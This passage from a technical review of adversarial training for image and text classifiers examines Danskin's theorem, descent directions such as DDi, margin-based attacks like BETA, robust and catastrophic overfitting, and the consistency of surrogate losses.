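where $\mathcal R(\theta)$ is the set of worst perturbations. If there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, then $V$ is differentiable and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$. The defender can ignore the fact that $\delta^*$ itself changes with $\theta$ and differentiate as if it were fixed.

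In a corollary, Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the negative gradient at *any* worst perturbation is a descent direction for $V$, as long as it is not zero. This would make ties harmless, since PGD would only have to find one of the tied perturbations.

The proof contains a sign error. Let $u$ be the gradient at the chosen perturbation. Mądry and colleagues substitute $h = u$ into Danskin's formula and find a slope of at least $\|u\|^2$, so $V$ rises in the direction of $u$. If $V$ were differentiable, it would therefore fall in the direction of $-u$. But when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, $V$ can have a kink and rise in both directions. Substituting $h = -u$ shows that a small step along $-u$ lowers $V$ only if $u$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied perturbation.

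They did acknowledge two other gaps. ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, but they expected this to be harmless because the exceptional points are so rare. PGD finds only local peaks of the loss, so they applied the theorem to a smaller perturbation set in which the local peak is the highest point. At best, this guarantees progress against an attacker confined to that smaller set.

### A step that raises the robust loss

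In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample in which the step increases the robust loss at any learning rate. Cevher, one of the paper's authors, gives a very short counterexample in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (2023). Let the loss be $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the robust loss is $V(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so the attack can return any of them. If it returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ leads to $\theta = -\eta$, which raises the robust loss from 0 to $\eta$.

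One could object that $\theta = 0$ is already the best choice, so no step could have helped. Adding a second parameter answers this. Let

$$g(\theta, \delta) = 1 + \theta_2 + 2\theta_1\delta, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1, \qquad V(\theta) = 1 + \theta_2 + 2|\theta_1|.$$

At $\theta = (0, 0)$ all perturbations are again tied, but now the defender can lower the robust loss by reducing $\theta_2$. The gradient at $\delta = 1$ is (2, 1). The table shows gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming the attack returns $\delta = 1$ whenever perturbations are tied.

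| Step | Attack used | Parameters after the step | Loss on that attack | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | +1 | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −1 | (0, −0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | +1 | (−0.2, −0.3) | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −1 | (0, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first step halves the loss on the attack the defender trained on, but the attacker then switches to $\delta = -1$ and the robust loss rises by 0.3. A smaller learning rate $\eta$ still increases the robust loss, which is $1 + 3\eta$ after the step.

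Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties have much the same effect. If training starts from $\theta = (0.01, 0)$, the only worst perturbation is $\delta = 1$, so Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step lowers the robust loss, but the learning rate must be below about 0.013. At 0.1, the robust loss rises from 1.02 to 1.28. Near-ties also seem to be typical. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* reports widely separated perturbations with similar losses, as do Mądry and colleagues.

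### The corrected direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several worst perturbations at once. Let $G$ be a matrix whose $M$ columns are the gradients at $M$ perturbations. DDi finds the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length, then moves in the opposite direction:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0,\; \sum_m \alpha_m = 1} \|G\alpha\|^2, \qquad h = -\frac{G\alpha^*}{\|G\alpha^*\|}.$$

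If the shortest average is not zero, it has a positive inner product with every column of $G$, so a small step along $h$ lowers the loss on all $M$ perturbations. In the two-parameter example, the gradients at $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their shortest average is (0, 1), so DDi reduces $\theta_2$ and leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged. The robust loss falls to 0.9 after one step and 0.8 after two.

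Ordinary gradient descent also reached 0.8 after two steps, because the second attack undid the harm from the first. This example is convex, which makes such cancellation more dependable than it would be in a deep network. Still, it suggests one way training can make progress even though some steps increase the robust loss.

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster with DDi than with PGD training, and that training was more stable. This advantage applies to the early stages of training, and to networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales internal features using their average and spread over the current batch). For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still gave better results. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge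 this and say current theory cannot explain it. Cevher writes in the lecture slides that, in practice, "the lack of descent does not seem to matter."

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later found that DDi's apparent gains on text classifiers came mostly from a side effect. It tested classifiers of film reviews against PWWS, an attack that substitutes words. DDi divides each update by its length, and this step alone makes a classifier extremely confident, which disrupts the attack's search. An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the logits by a constant fitted on ordinary data, searching for adversarial examples on the rescaled model, and then using them against the original.

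| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | – |
| Ordinary, normalised updates | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| PGD | 26.7% | – |
| PGD, normalised updates | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| DDi | 61.1% | 23.1% |

After rescaling, DDi was slightly worse than PGD training. Its accuracy rose to about 31% when each training attack took five or seven steps instead of three, so some of the benefit may be real, although results varied a lot between runs. This is a reason to check the CIFAR-10 gains with attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits, though it does not show that those gains were false too.

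### Settling for a local solution

Since finding the best parameters is infeasible, a natural fallback is to look for what Cevher calls a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by slightly changing their own.

A point where neither player can gain by moving alone need not exist, even for a simple smooth loss. Suppose the loss is $(\theta - \delta)^2$, where the defender chooses $\theta$ to minimise it and the attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise it, both between −1 and 1. The attacker can always gain by moving away from $\theta$, so it can only settle at −1 or 1. The defender then moves to the same point, where the loss is zero, and the attacker moves to the other end. The defender's original problem, in which it commits to $\theta$ first, does have a solution at $\theta = 0$, which limits the loss to 1.

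Approximate local solutions are guaranteed to exist, but they can be hard to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) proved that finding one is PPAD-complete when the loss is neither convex for the defender nor concave for the attacker. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general algorithm, and it includes finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game. In ordinary minimisation of a smooth loss, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximately stationary point in polynomial time.

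The theorem does not quite cover adversarial training. Its hard cases use constraints that tie the two players' choices together, whereas the set of perturbations available to an image attacker may not depend on the network's parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) proved PPAD-completeness for another version, in which the game is symmetric and both players must use the same strategy. A network's parameters and an image perturbation are not interchangeable, so that result does not cover adversarial training either.

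### How hard typical networks are

The standard reply to all these results is that trained networks are not worst cases. The best-known evidence is that the loss peaks Mądry and colleagues found with PGD had similar heights. The loss dipped between two peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point. If nearly all peaks are about equally high, finding any one of them is almost as good as finding the highest.

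Mądry and colleagues note that similar losses across runs do not rule out a much higher peak that every run missed. Even a small difference in loss can decide whether an image near the decision boundary counts as robust, so restarts also affect the measured accuracy. Their MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against one run of 40-step PGD and 90.4% accurate against the worst of 20 runs. With 100 steps and 20 runs, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

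Comparing attacks with exact answers is more informative, and Marro and Lombardi did this for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed the true distance from each input to the nearest point with a different prediction, then estimated it with a pool of seven standard attacks. On average, the attacks overestimated the distance by between 2.04% and 4.65%, which is good evidence that the lower level can be much easier in practice than in theory. However, Marro and Lombardi had to choose networks on which the exact solver would finish, so the sample may favour easy cases, and the result may not extend to the far larger networks in current use.

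Evidence that training solves the upper level well is weaker. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, even though the corollary they relied on is false. A falling loss shows that the gradient steps are useful on average, but not how close the final parameters are to the best ones. For networks of that size, there is no exact solution to compare them with.

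## Replacing classification error with a smooth loss

Gradient methods cannot directly optimise the 0-1 loss, so Mądry and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender the same smooth surrogate, the cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this surrogate suits the defender but not the attacker. Work in statistical learning theory has found that, for some data, the usual surrogates can mislead the defender too.

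### Why the attacker needs a different objective

In the original problem, both players' objectives depend only on classification error. The defender can safely replace the error with an upper bound, because lowering the bound also limits the error. Cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is such a bound. If a network misclassifies an input, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the rescaled loss is at least 1. The rescaled loss is also never negative, so if it averages 0.1, the network is wrong on at most 10% of inputs.

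The attacker wants the classification error to be high, but raising an upper bound on the error doesn't ensure that. A perturbation may greatly increase the cross-entropy without changing the prediction. The attacker should maximise the error itself, or a lower bound on it. Robey and colleagues conclude that the two players need different objectives, which makes adversarial training a fully bi-level problem rather than a min-max one.

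They illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier. Suppose there are ten classes, and one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.11 = 2.21$. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. This prediction is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and fails, even though the second would have succeeded.

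Cross-entropy can be misleading about whether a prediction is correct only within a limited range. With $K$ classes, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least $1/K$, so a cross-entropy above $\ln K$ always means an error. A value below $\ln 2$ always means a correct prediction. For ten classes, the uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 2.30. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this is possible only if the number of classes also grows.

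The paper's second example shows that an attacker can face that choice with a real classifier, which the ten-class example does not show. The classifier is linear, with two features and the logits $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The input $(0, -1)$ belongs to the first class, and the attacker may move it by a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker's objective | Perturbed input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
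|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | correct |
| Highest wrong logit relative to the true one | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | wrong |

Cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong classes together. The diagonal move raises the third class's score above the first's but lowers the second's, so its total effect on the loss is slightly smaller.

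### Does cross-entropy training lose every guarantee?

Robey and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that training against a cross-entropy attacker guarantees no improvement in robustness. This goes too far. If the attacker really finds the highest cross-entropy in the perturbation set, that value is at least as high as the cross-entropy of any perturbation that causes an error. Therefore

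$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf 1\left[\hat y_\theta(x+\delta) \ne y\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big).$$

An average robust loss of 0.07 would guarantee a robust error (one minus robust accuracy) of at most about 10%. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves the two-class version of this bound for a broad family of losses.

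The choice of attacker affects how tight the bound is. In the ten-class example, the cross-entropy attacker gives a bound of 3.2 on an error that cannot exceed 1, while the perturbation that causes the error gives 1.03. The bound is guaranteed only if the attacker finds the exact maximum. PGD may stop at a lower local maximum, in which case neither objective guarantees a bound.

### The negative margin

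The negative margin for a wrong class $j$ is the amount by which its logit exceeds that of the true class:

$$M_\theta(x, y)_j = f_\theta(x)_j - f_\theta(x)_y, \qquad j \ne y.$$

Ties aside, the network misclassifies an input exactly when at least one of these margins is positive. The attacker can therefore look for the largest margin over all perturbations and wrong classes. If it is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error. If it is negative, the perturbation set contains no adversarial example. Maximising the margin thus always solves the attacker's original problem, and unlike the 0-1 loss, the margin has a useful gradient. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is still hard, however, and no easier than finding its worst perturbation.

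Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the same margins:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{M_\theta(x,y)_j}\Big).$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term and a larger margin always means a larger cross-entropy, so the two attackers choose the same perturbation. Their choices can differ only with three or more classes, because the terms from several moderately negative margins can add up to more than the term from a single small positive margin.

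Mianjy and Arora developed a related method for two classes. Robey and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a bi-level problem. The attacker maximises a reflected version of the cross-entropy. Let $t$ be the score for the true class minus the score for the other. The usual loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-t})$. Reflecting it about the origin gives $-\log(1 + e^{t})$, which is always negative, so it is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss.

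Both losses increase as $t$ falls, so the same perturbation maximises both, but their gradients differ. At $t = 10$, where the network is confidently correct, the slope of the usual loss is about −0.00005 and that of the reflected loss is almost −1. An attack whose step length depends on the gradient therefore moves much further on the reflected loss than on the usual one, where it barely moves. PGD with sign steps would take the same path on either loss, unless the small gradient rounds to zero. Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD on the reflected loss converges, and they bound the number of training steps for networks with one hidden layer on data that a linear classifier can separate. Their guarantee does not extend to deep image classifiers.

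### The BETA attack and BETA training

Robey and colleagues turn the negative margin into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each image it works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation for every wrong class.
2. For each of these classes, take a fixed number of gradient steps that increase its margin, projecting back into the perturbation set after each step.
3. Compare the final margins and return the perturbation with the largest one.

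BETA training then updates the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy on that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E\; \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta^*), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \; \max_{j \ne y}\, M_\theta(x+\delta, y)_j.$$

The update treats $\delta^*$ as fixed, which Danskin's theorem justifies only when both players have the same objective. Two perturbations with equal margins can also have different cross-entropies, so the defender's loss may depend on which one the attack returns.

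A smoother variant uses the perturbations for all the wrong classes and gives those with larger margins more weight. Its objective is an upper bound on the largest margin, because the entropy term that Robey and colleagues add is never negative. They describe the objective as a lower bound, but this mistake has little effect, since the variant still finds the perturbation for each wrong class by maximising that class's margin.

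On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then on RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps was nearly as strong an attack as AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. Robust accuracies under BETA were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. For the strongest network, they were 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. However, AutoAttack's targeted version of Auto-PGD, also run for 30 steps, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine networks. The results support targeting margins, which Croce and Hein had already built into AutoAttack, more than they support BETA in particular.

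### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020, is a fall in robust accuracy on test images as adversarial training continues. This accuracy typically peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate. Developers can limit the fall by early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on separate validation images.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and compared the best checkpoint with the last. They included TRADES and MART, which use weighted losses, and tested each network with FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and Auto-PGD. The table gives the lowest of the five results.

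| Training method | Natural accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
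| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With early stopping, BETA training is comparable to the other methods. The ten-step version is 0.7 points more robust than PGD training and has 1.7 points higher natural accuracy. MART is 0.5 points more robust than ten-step BETA, but its natural accuracy is more than six points lower. The methods differ much more at the last checkpoint, where PGD, TRADES and MART have lost between 2.4 and 4.2 points, while BETA has lost less than 0.5 points for every number of steps tested.

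Robey and colleagues say that their formulation eliminates robust overfitting, which they attribute to the use of cross-entropy for the attack. The experiment shows a large reduction, but "eliminates" is a little strong, because the network from 20-step BETA training still lost 1.3 points between its best and last checkpoints under 10-step PGD. The size of the effect also depends on the attack. The PGD-trained network lost 6.5 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.7 under Auto-PGD, which should be the stronger attack. A full AutoAttack evaluation of these networks would help to settle the size of the gap.

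The cause of BETA's improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. BETA runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, so a ten-step attack takes 90 gradient steps per image where PGD takes ten. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training much slower. They also tried PGD and TRADES with up to 20 steps, still far fewer than BETA takes. The benefit could come from the extra search, the greater variety of perturbations, or the new objective. Running PGD from nine random starts on each image would help separate these possibilities.

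The mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error also does not fully explain robust overfitting. Overfitting is a growing gap between performance on training images and performance on test images. The mismatch affects both sets and is present from the start of training, so it does not by itself explain a decline that begins after the learning rate falls. A two-class dataset would test this, because the cross-entropy and margin attacks have the same objective there. If the mismatch were the whole cause, robust overfitting should not occur on such a dataset. The current evidence comes from one small architecture and one dataset, and is best read as showing that BETA training reduces robust overfitting in that setting.

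### Calibration and consistency

The defender's side of the substitution has its own theory, which mostly deals with two classes. The labels are $y = \pm 1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. The surrogate is a function $\phi$ of $t = y f(x)$, where $t$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Two common choices are the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-t})$, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy, and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - t)$. Both are convex, meaning their graphs never curve downwards, which makes them easier to minimise.

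An upper bound on the error is reassuring when the loss is close to zero. If the labels are noisy or the classes overlap, however, even the best classifier has a substantial loss. The defender then needs to know whether minimising the loss also leads to the lowest possible error. A surrogate is consistent if it always does. Writing $R^\varepsilon(f)$ for the robust error and $R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)$ for the average robust loss, consistency requires that for every data distribution and every sequence of classifiers $f_1, f_2, \dots$

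$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f_n) \to \inf_f R^\varepsilon_\phi(f) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R^\varepsilon(f_n) \to \inf_f R^\varepsilon(f).$$

Calibration is the consistency requirement applied to a single input whose label is random with fixed probabilities, and it is easier to check. When there is no attacker and the classifier can be any function, calibration and consistency are equivalent. In that setting, a convex loss has both properties exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The logistic and hinge losses meet this condition.

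The equivalence fails when there is an attacker, because the robust loss at one input depends on the scores at all nearby inputs. The defender therefore cannot choose the best score for each input separately. Calibration is still necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives an example, adapted from earlier work, in which the robust loss is close to its minimum but the robust error is 100%. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the attacker can move any point to any other point in the ball. Since the inputs carry no information about the label, a classifier does best by giving every point the same label, for an error of 50%. If a classifier instead gives a score of 0.01 to the centre of the ball and −0.01 to every other point, the attacker can move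 every negative example to the centre and every positive example away from it, so the robust error is 100%. The robust logistic loss is then 0.698, and the minimum is 0.693. Moving both scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

The example works for every convex loss because, when the two labels are equally likely, a score of zero minimises the expected loss. Scores near zero are exactly the ones that can change sign within a small region. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. Under mild conditions on the loss, a surrogate is consistent for robust error if and only if

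$$\inf_t \; \tfrac12 \phi(t) + \tfrac12 \phi(-t) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

Convex losses always give equality, so they fail the condition. The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1, \max(0, 1 - t/\rho))$, satisfies it. This loss equals 1 at zero but averages ½ over $t = \rho$ and $t = -\rho$, so a score away from zero has a lower expected loss even when both labels are equally likely. A sigmoid loss shifted to the right, $1/(1 + e^{t - \tau})$ with $\tau > 0$, also satisfies the condition. These losses have a practical drawback. The $\rho$-margin loss, for example, is flat for all negative $t$, so an input that the network misclassifies contributes no gradient.

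Separating the attacker's objective from the defender's does not remove the problem. With two classes, the perturbation with the largest negative margin also has the highest logistic loss. Robey and colleagues' formulation is then identical to the usual min-max problem, and the ball example applies to it unchanged. They mention a consistency analysis of BETA as future work.

### The dispute over convex losses

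The result for convex losses took several years and a few corrections to settle. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1. Moving an input by up to $\varepsilon$ changes such a classifier's score by up to $\varepsilon$, so an example counts as an error whenever $t \le \varepsilon$. A calibrated loss must therefore penalise scores between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ more than scores outside this range, even when the labels are evenly split. No convex loss does this, because $\phi(t) + \phi(-t)$ is lowest at zero.

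Bao and colleagues observed this effect in a small simulation with a radius of 0.1. The best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of the points close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. The best one under a shifted ramp loss, which is not convex, left only 1.2%, but the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unperturbed points.

The original version of the paper also stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) showed that this is false in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They built a distribution on a disc in which some labels are flipped, with probabilities chosen so that the most robust linear classifier stays the same but any continuous surrogate leads to a different one. Without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss, including the non-convex losses that Bao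 and colleagues had proposed, is consistent for linear classifiers. Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrected version and fixed their definition of calibration. Their main results still held with small changes.

In this exchange, Awasthi and colleagues disputed the step from calibration to consistency. They agree that convex losses are not calibrated, and they extend that claim to further models, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and to the losses used in adversarial training, which take the maximum over perturbations. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reaches the same conclusion under a weaker definition of calibration. Robey and colleagues instead describe the exchange as a challenge to the claim that convex losses are not calibrated.

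Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, raised a different objection, that earlier papers had counted a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. This convention makes convex losses inconsistent even without an attacker. If an input is equally likely to have either label, a score of zero minimises the loss but is always counted as an error, while any other score is wrong only half the time. The earlier negative results might therefore have come from the definition. Meunier and colleagues repeated the analysis with the usual rule, which assigns a score of zero to one of the classes, and found that convex losses are still inconsistent, as are ordinary sigmoid losses. They conjectured that shifted sigmoid losses would be consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed then proved.

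Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem is compatible with the finding that no continuous loss is consistent for linear classifiers, because it lets the defender choose any function. A linear classifier may be unable to produce the scores that minimise the loss. A neural network of fixed size falls between these cases, and neither theorem covers it.

### When convex losses are safe

Consistency is a demanding standard because it must hold for every distribution, but several results show that convex losses work under reasonable conditions. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust error, any loss that is calibrated without an attacker is also consistent when an attacker is present. Such a classifier exists, for example, when the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

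When the classes overlap, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique. Unique here means that the best classifiers differ only in regions whose labels can be changed freely without affecting the robust error. The ball example violates this condition, because labelling everything positive and labelling everything negative are both optimal, but most mixtures of the two are worse.

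The condition can fail when the two classes are overlapping bell curves of equal size and width. The best robust classifier is unique as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the centres. At half the distance, the attacker can move both classes to the same place, so both labels are equally likely at every point and the guarantee for convex losses no longer holds.

Frank's 2025 paper also bounds how quickly the error falls as the loss approaches its minimum. The bound depends on how uncertain the labels are after the best possible attack. If one label has a probability of at least 75% at every attacked input, then for the logistic loss, the robust error exceeds its minimum by at most about 20 times the amount by which the robust loss exceeds its own. Coming within 0.005 of the lowest loss would then guarantee an error within 10 percentage points of the lowest error.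 The factor grows without limit as the labels become less certain.

The TRADES bound in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) instead uses an ordinary calibrated loss for the natural error and adds a separate term for inputs near the boundary.

It is difficult to check whether real images meet the conditions for convex losses, because the 2025 condition concerns the data after an optimal attack. Photographs usually have clear labels, but Frank notes that clear labels on the original data do not guarantee clear labels on the attacked data, and that it is an open question which distributions keep their labels clear. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a robust error of zero is probably not achievable, because some attacked images no longer fit their labels.

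## Reducing two levels to one: implicit gradients, optimality penalties and bounds

The attacker and the defender can both differentiate a smooth loss, but the attacker's best perturbation still changes whenever the defender changes the parameters. Researchers have reduced this nested problem to a single level in three ways: differentiating through the attacker's response, penalising any perturbation that is not the attacker's best, and replacing the worst case with a bound that needs no search.

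### The total derivative

Suppose the attacker has a single best perturbation $\delta^*(\theta)$ for each $\theta$, and that it varies smoothly. The chain rule then gives the slope of the defender's loss:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\, f\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, \delta^*) + \left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta f(\theta, \delta^*).$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term, which treats the perturbation as fixed. The second term accounts for how the perturbation changes with the parameters. The matrix $d\delta^*/d\theta$ is called the implicit gradient because the attacker's problem determines $\delta^*$ without giving a formula for it. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, this matrix has about 34 billion entries per image, so practical methods compute only its product with $\nabla_\delta f$.

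If the limits on the perturbation play no part, $\nabla_\delta g$ is zero at the attacker's maximum and has to stay zero as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}\, g\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\delta\theta}\, g.$$

This requires second derivatives of the attacker's gain and the solution of a linear system with one equation per colour value.

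For example, suppose the attacker's gain is $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the defender's loss is $\delta^2$. Near $\theta = 0.5$, the attacker's best choice is $\delta = \theta$, so the defender's loss is $\theta^2$, which has a slope of 1 at $\theta = 0.5$. All of this slope comes from the second term, because $\theta$ does not appear in $\delta^2$. A defender who treats the perturbation as fixed computes a slope of zero and leaves $\theta$ at 0.5, although moving it to 0 would eliminate the loss.

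The term vanishes when the defender's loss is the same as the attacker's gain. In the example, the derivative of the gain with respect to $\delta$ is $\theta - \delta$, which is zero at $\theta = \delta = 0.5$. At $\theta = 2$, the limit holds the attacker at $\delta = 1$, where the derivative is 1, but the implicit gradient is zero because a slight change in $\theta$ does not move $\delta^*$. Likewise, for each colour value in an image, either the loss is flat in that direction or the value is stuck at its limit. With a shared loss and an exact, unique maximiser, the usual gradient is therefore correct, in agreement with Danskin's theorem.

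In Zhang and colleagues' work on fast adversarial training, the optimality conditions in their proof imply that the second term is unnecessary when both levels share a loss and the perturbation maximises it exactly. In an appendix, however, they state that limits on the perturbation generally make the term necessary even with a shared loss. The term does matter when the perturbation maximises something other than the training loss, as it does in their method, Fast-BAT.

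### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Fast-BAT is a response to Fast-AT, which Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020. Fast-AT replaces the multi-step search in adversarial training with a random start, one sign step of size $1.25\varepsilon$ and a projection. It needs much less computation, but one-step training can fail abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network becomes almost completely vulnerable to multi-step attacks while still doing well against the one-step attack used in training.

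In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples was 42.64% accurate under ten-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 1.49% accurate at its last. The last checkpoint classified no image correctly under Auto-PGD, a much more severe failure than robust overfitting. Yet its accuracy under FGSM was 94.22%, well above its natural accuracy of 75.43%. A worst-case perturbation cannot raise accuracy, so the FGSM perturbations must have been making the images easier to classify, and a low training loss on them no longer indicated robustness.

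A single step works well only if the loss is close to linear across the perturbation set. If the loss curves sharply, the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss a full step away. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this linearity in 2020 with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means the two gradients are parallel. Alignment drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting sets in, and their method, Fast-AT-GA, adds a penalty to the training loss to keep alignment high. A larger radius makes catastrophic overfitting more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Fast-AT's robust accuracy without early stopping fell sharply once the radius exceeded 8/255.

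### How Fast-BAT works

Zhang and colleagues first work out which problem Fast-AT solves. Let $z$ be the starting perturbation, and suppose the attacker maximises a simplified gain:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \; (\delta - z)\cdot \operatorname{sign} \nabla_\delta\, g(\theta, z) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|\delta - z\|_2^2.$$

The first term is a linear approximation of the true gain, and the second penalises distance from $z$. Completing the square shows that the solution is the point in the perturbation set closest to $z + \eta \operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta\, g(\theta, z)$, which is exactly one PGD step. A slight change in the parameters almost never changes the sign of a derivative, so the solution does not change and the implicit gradient is zero. Fast-AT is therefore gradient descent on a bi-level problem with a very simple attacker.

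Fast-BAT uses the gradient itself in place of its sign, as an ordinary first-order approximation would. The attacker's best answer becomes

$$\delta^* = \Pi_{\mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)}\big(z + \eta\, \nabla_\delta\, g(\theta, z)\big),$$

and this perturbation does change with $\theta$. If a colour value ends up strictly inside its limits, its implicit gradient is $\eta$ times the derivative of the corresponding input gradient with respect to the parameters. If the projection has clipped the value, its implicit gradient is zero. Let $H$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each value inside its limits and a 0 for each clipped value. With learning rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the update is

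$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - r_1\, \nabla_\theta f(\theta, \delta^*) - r_2\, \eta\, \nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\, g \; H\, \nabla_\delta f(\theta, \delta^*).$$

Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Take one gradient step without the sign operation to obtain $z$.
2. Take a second such step from $z$ and project it to obtain $\delta^*$.
3. Compute the gradient of the training loss at $\delta^*$ with respect to both the parameters and the input.
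4. Set the clipped entries of the input gradient to zero, multiply what remains by the attacker's input gradient, and differentiate the resulting number with respect to the parameters. This gives the last term without forming a large matrix.
5. Update the parameters.

The general formula also contains the second derivatives of the attack loss with respect to the input. Zhang and colleagues set these to zero because ReLU networks are close to piecewise linear. Including these derivatives raised accuracy under PGD only from 48.83% to 49.13% at a radius of 8/255 and made training about a third slower.

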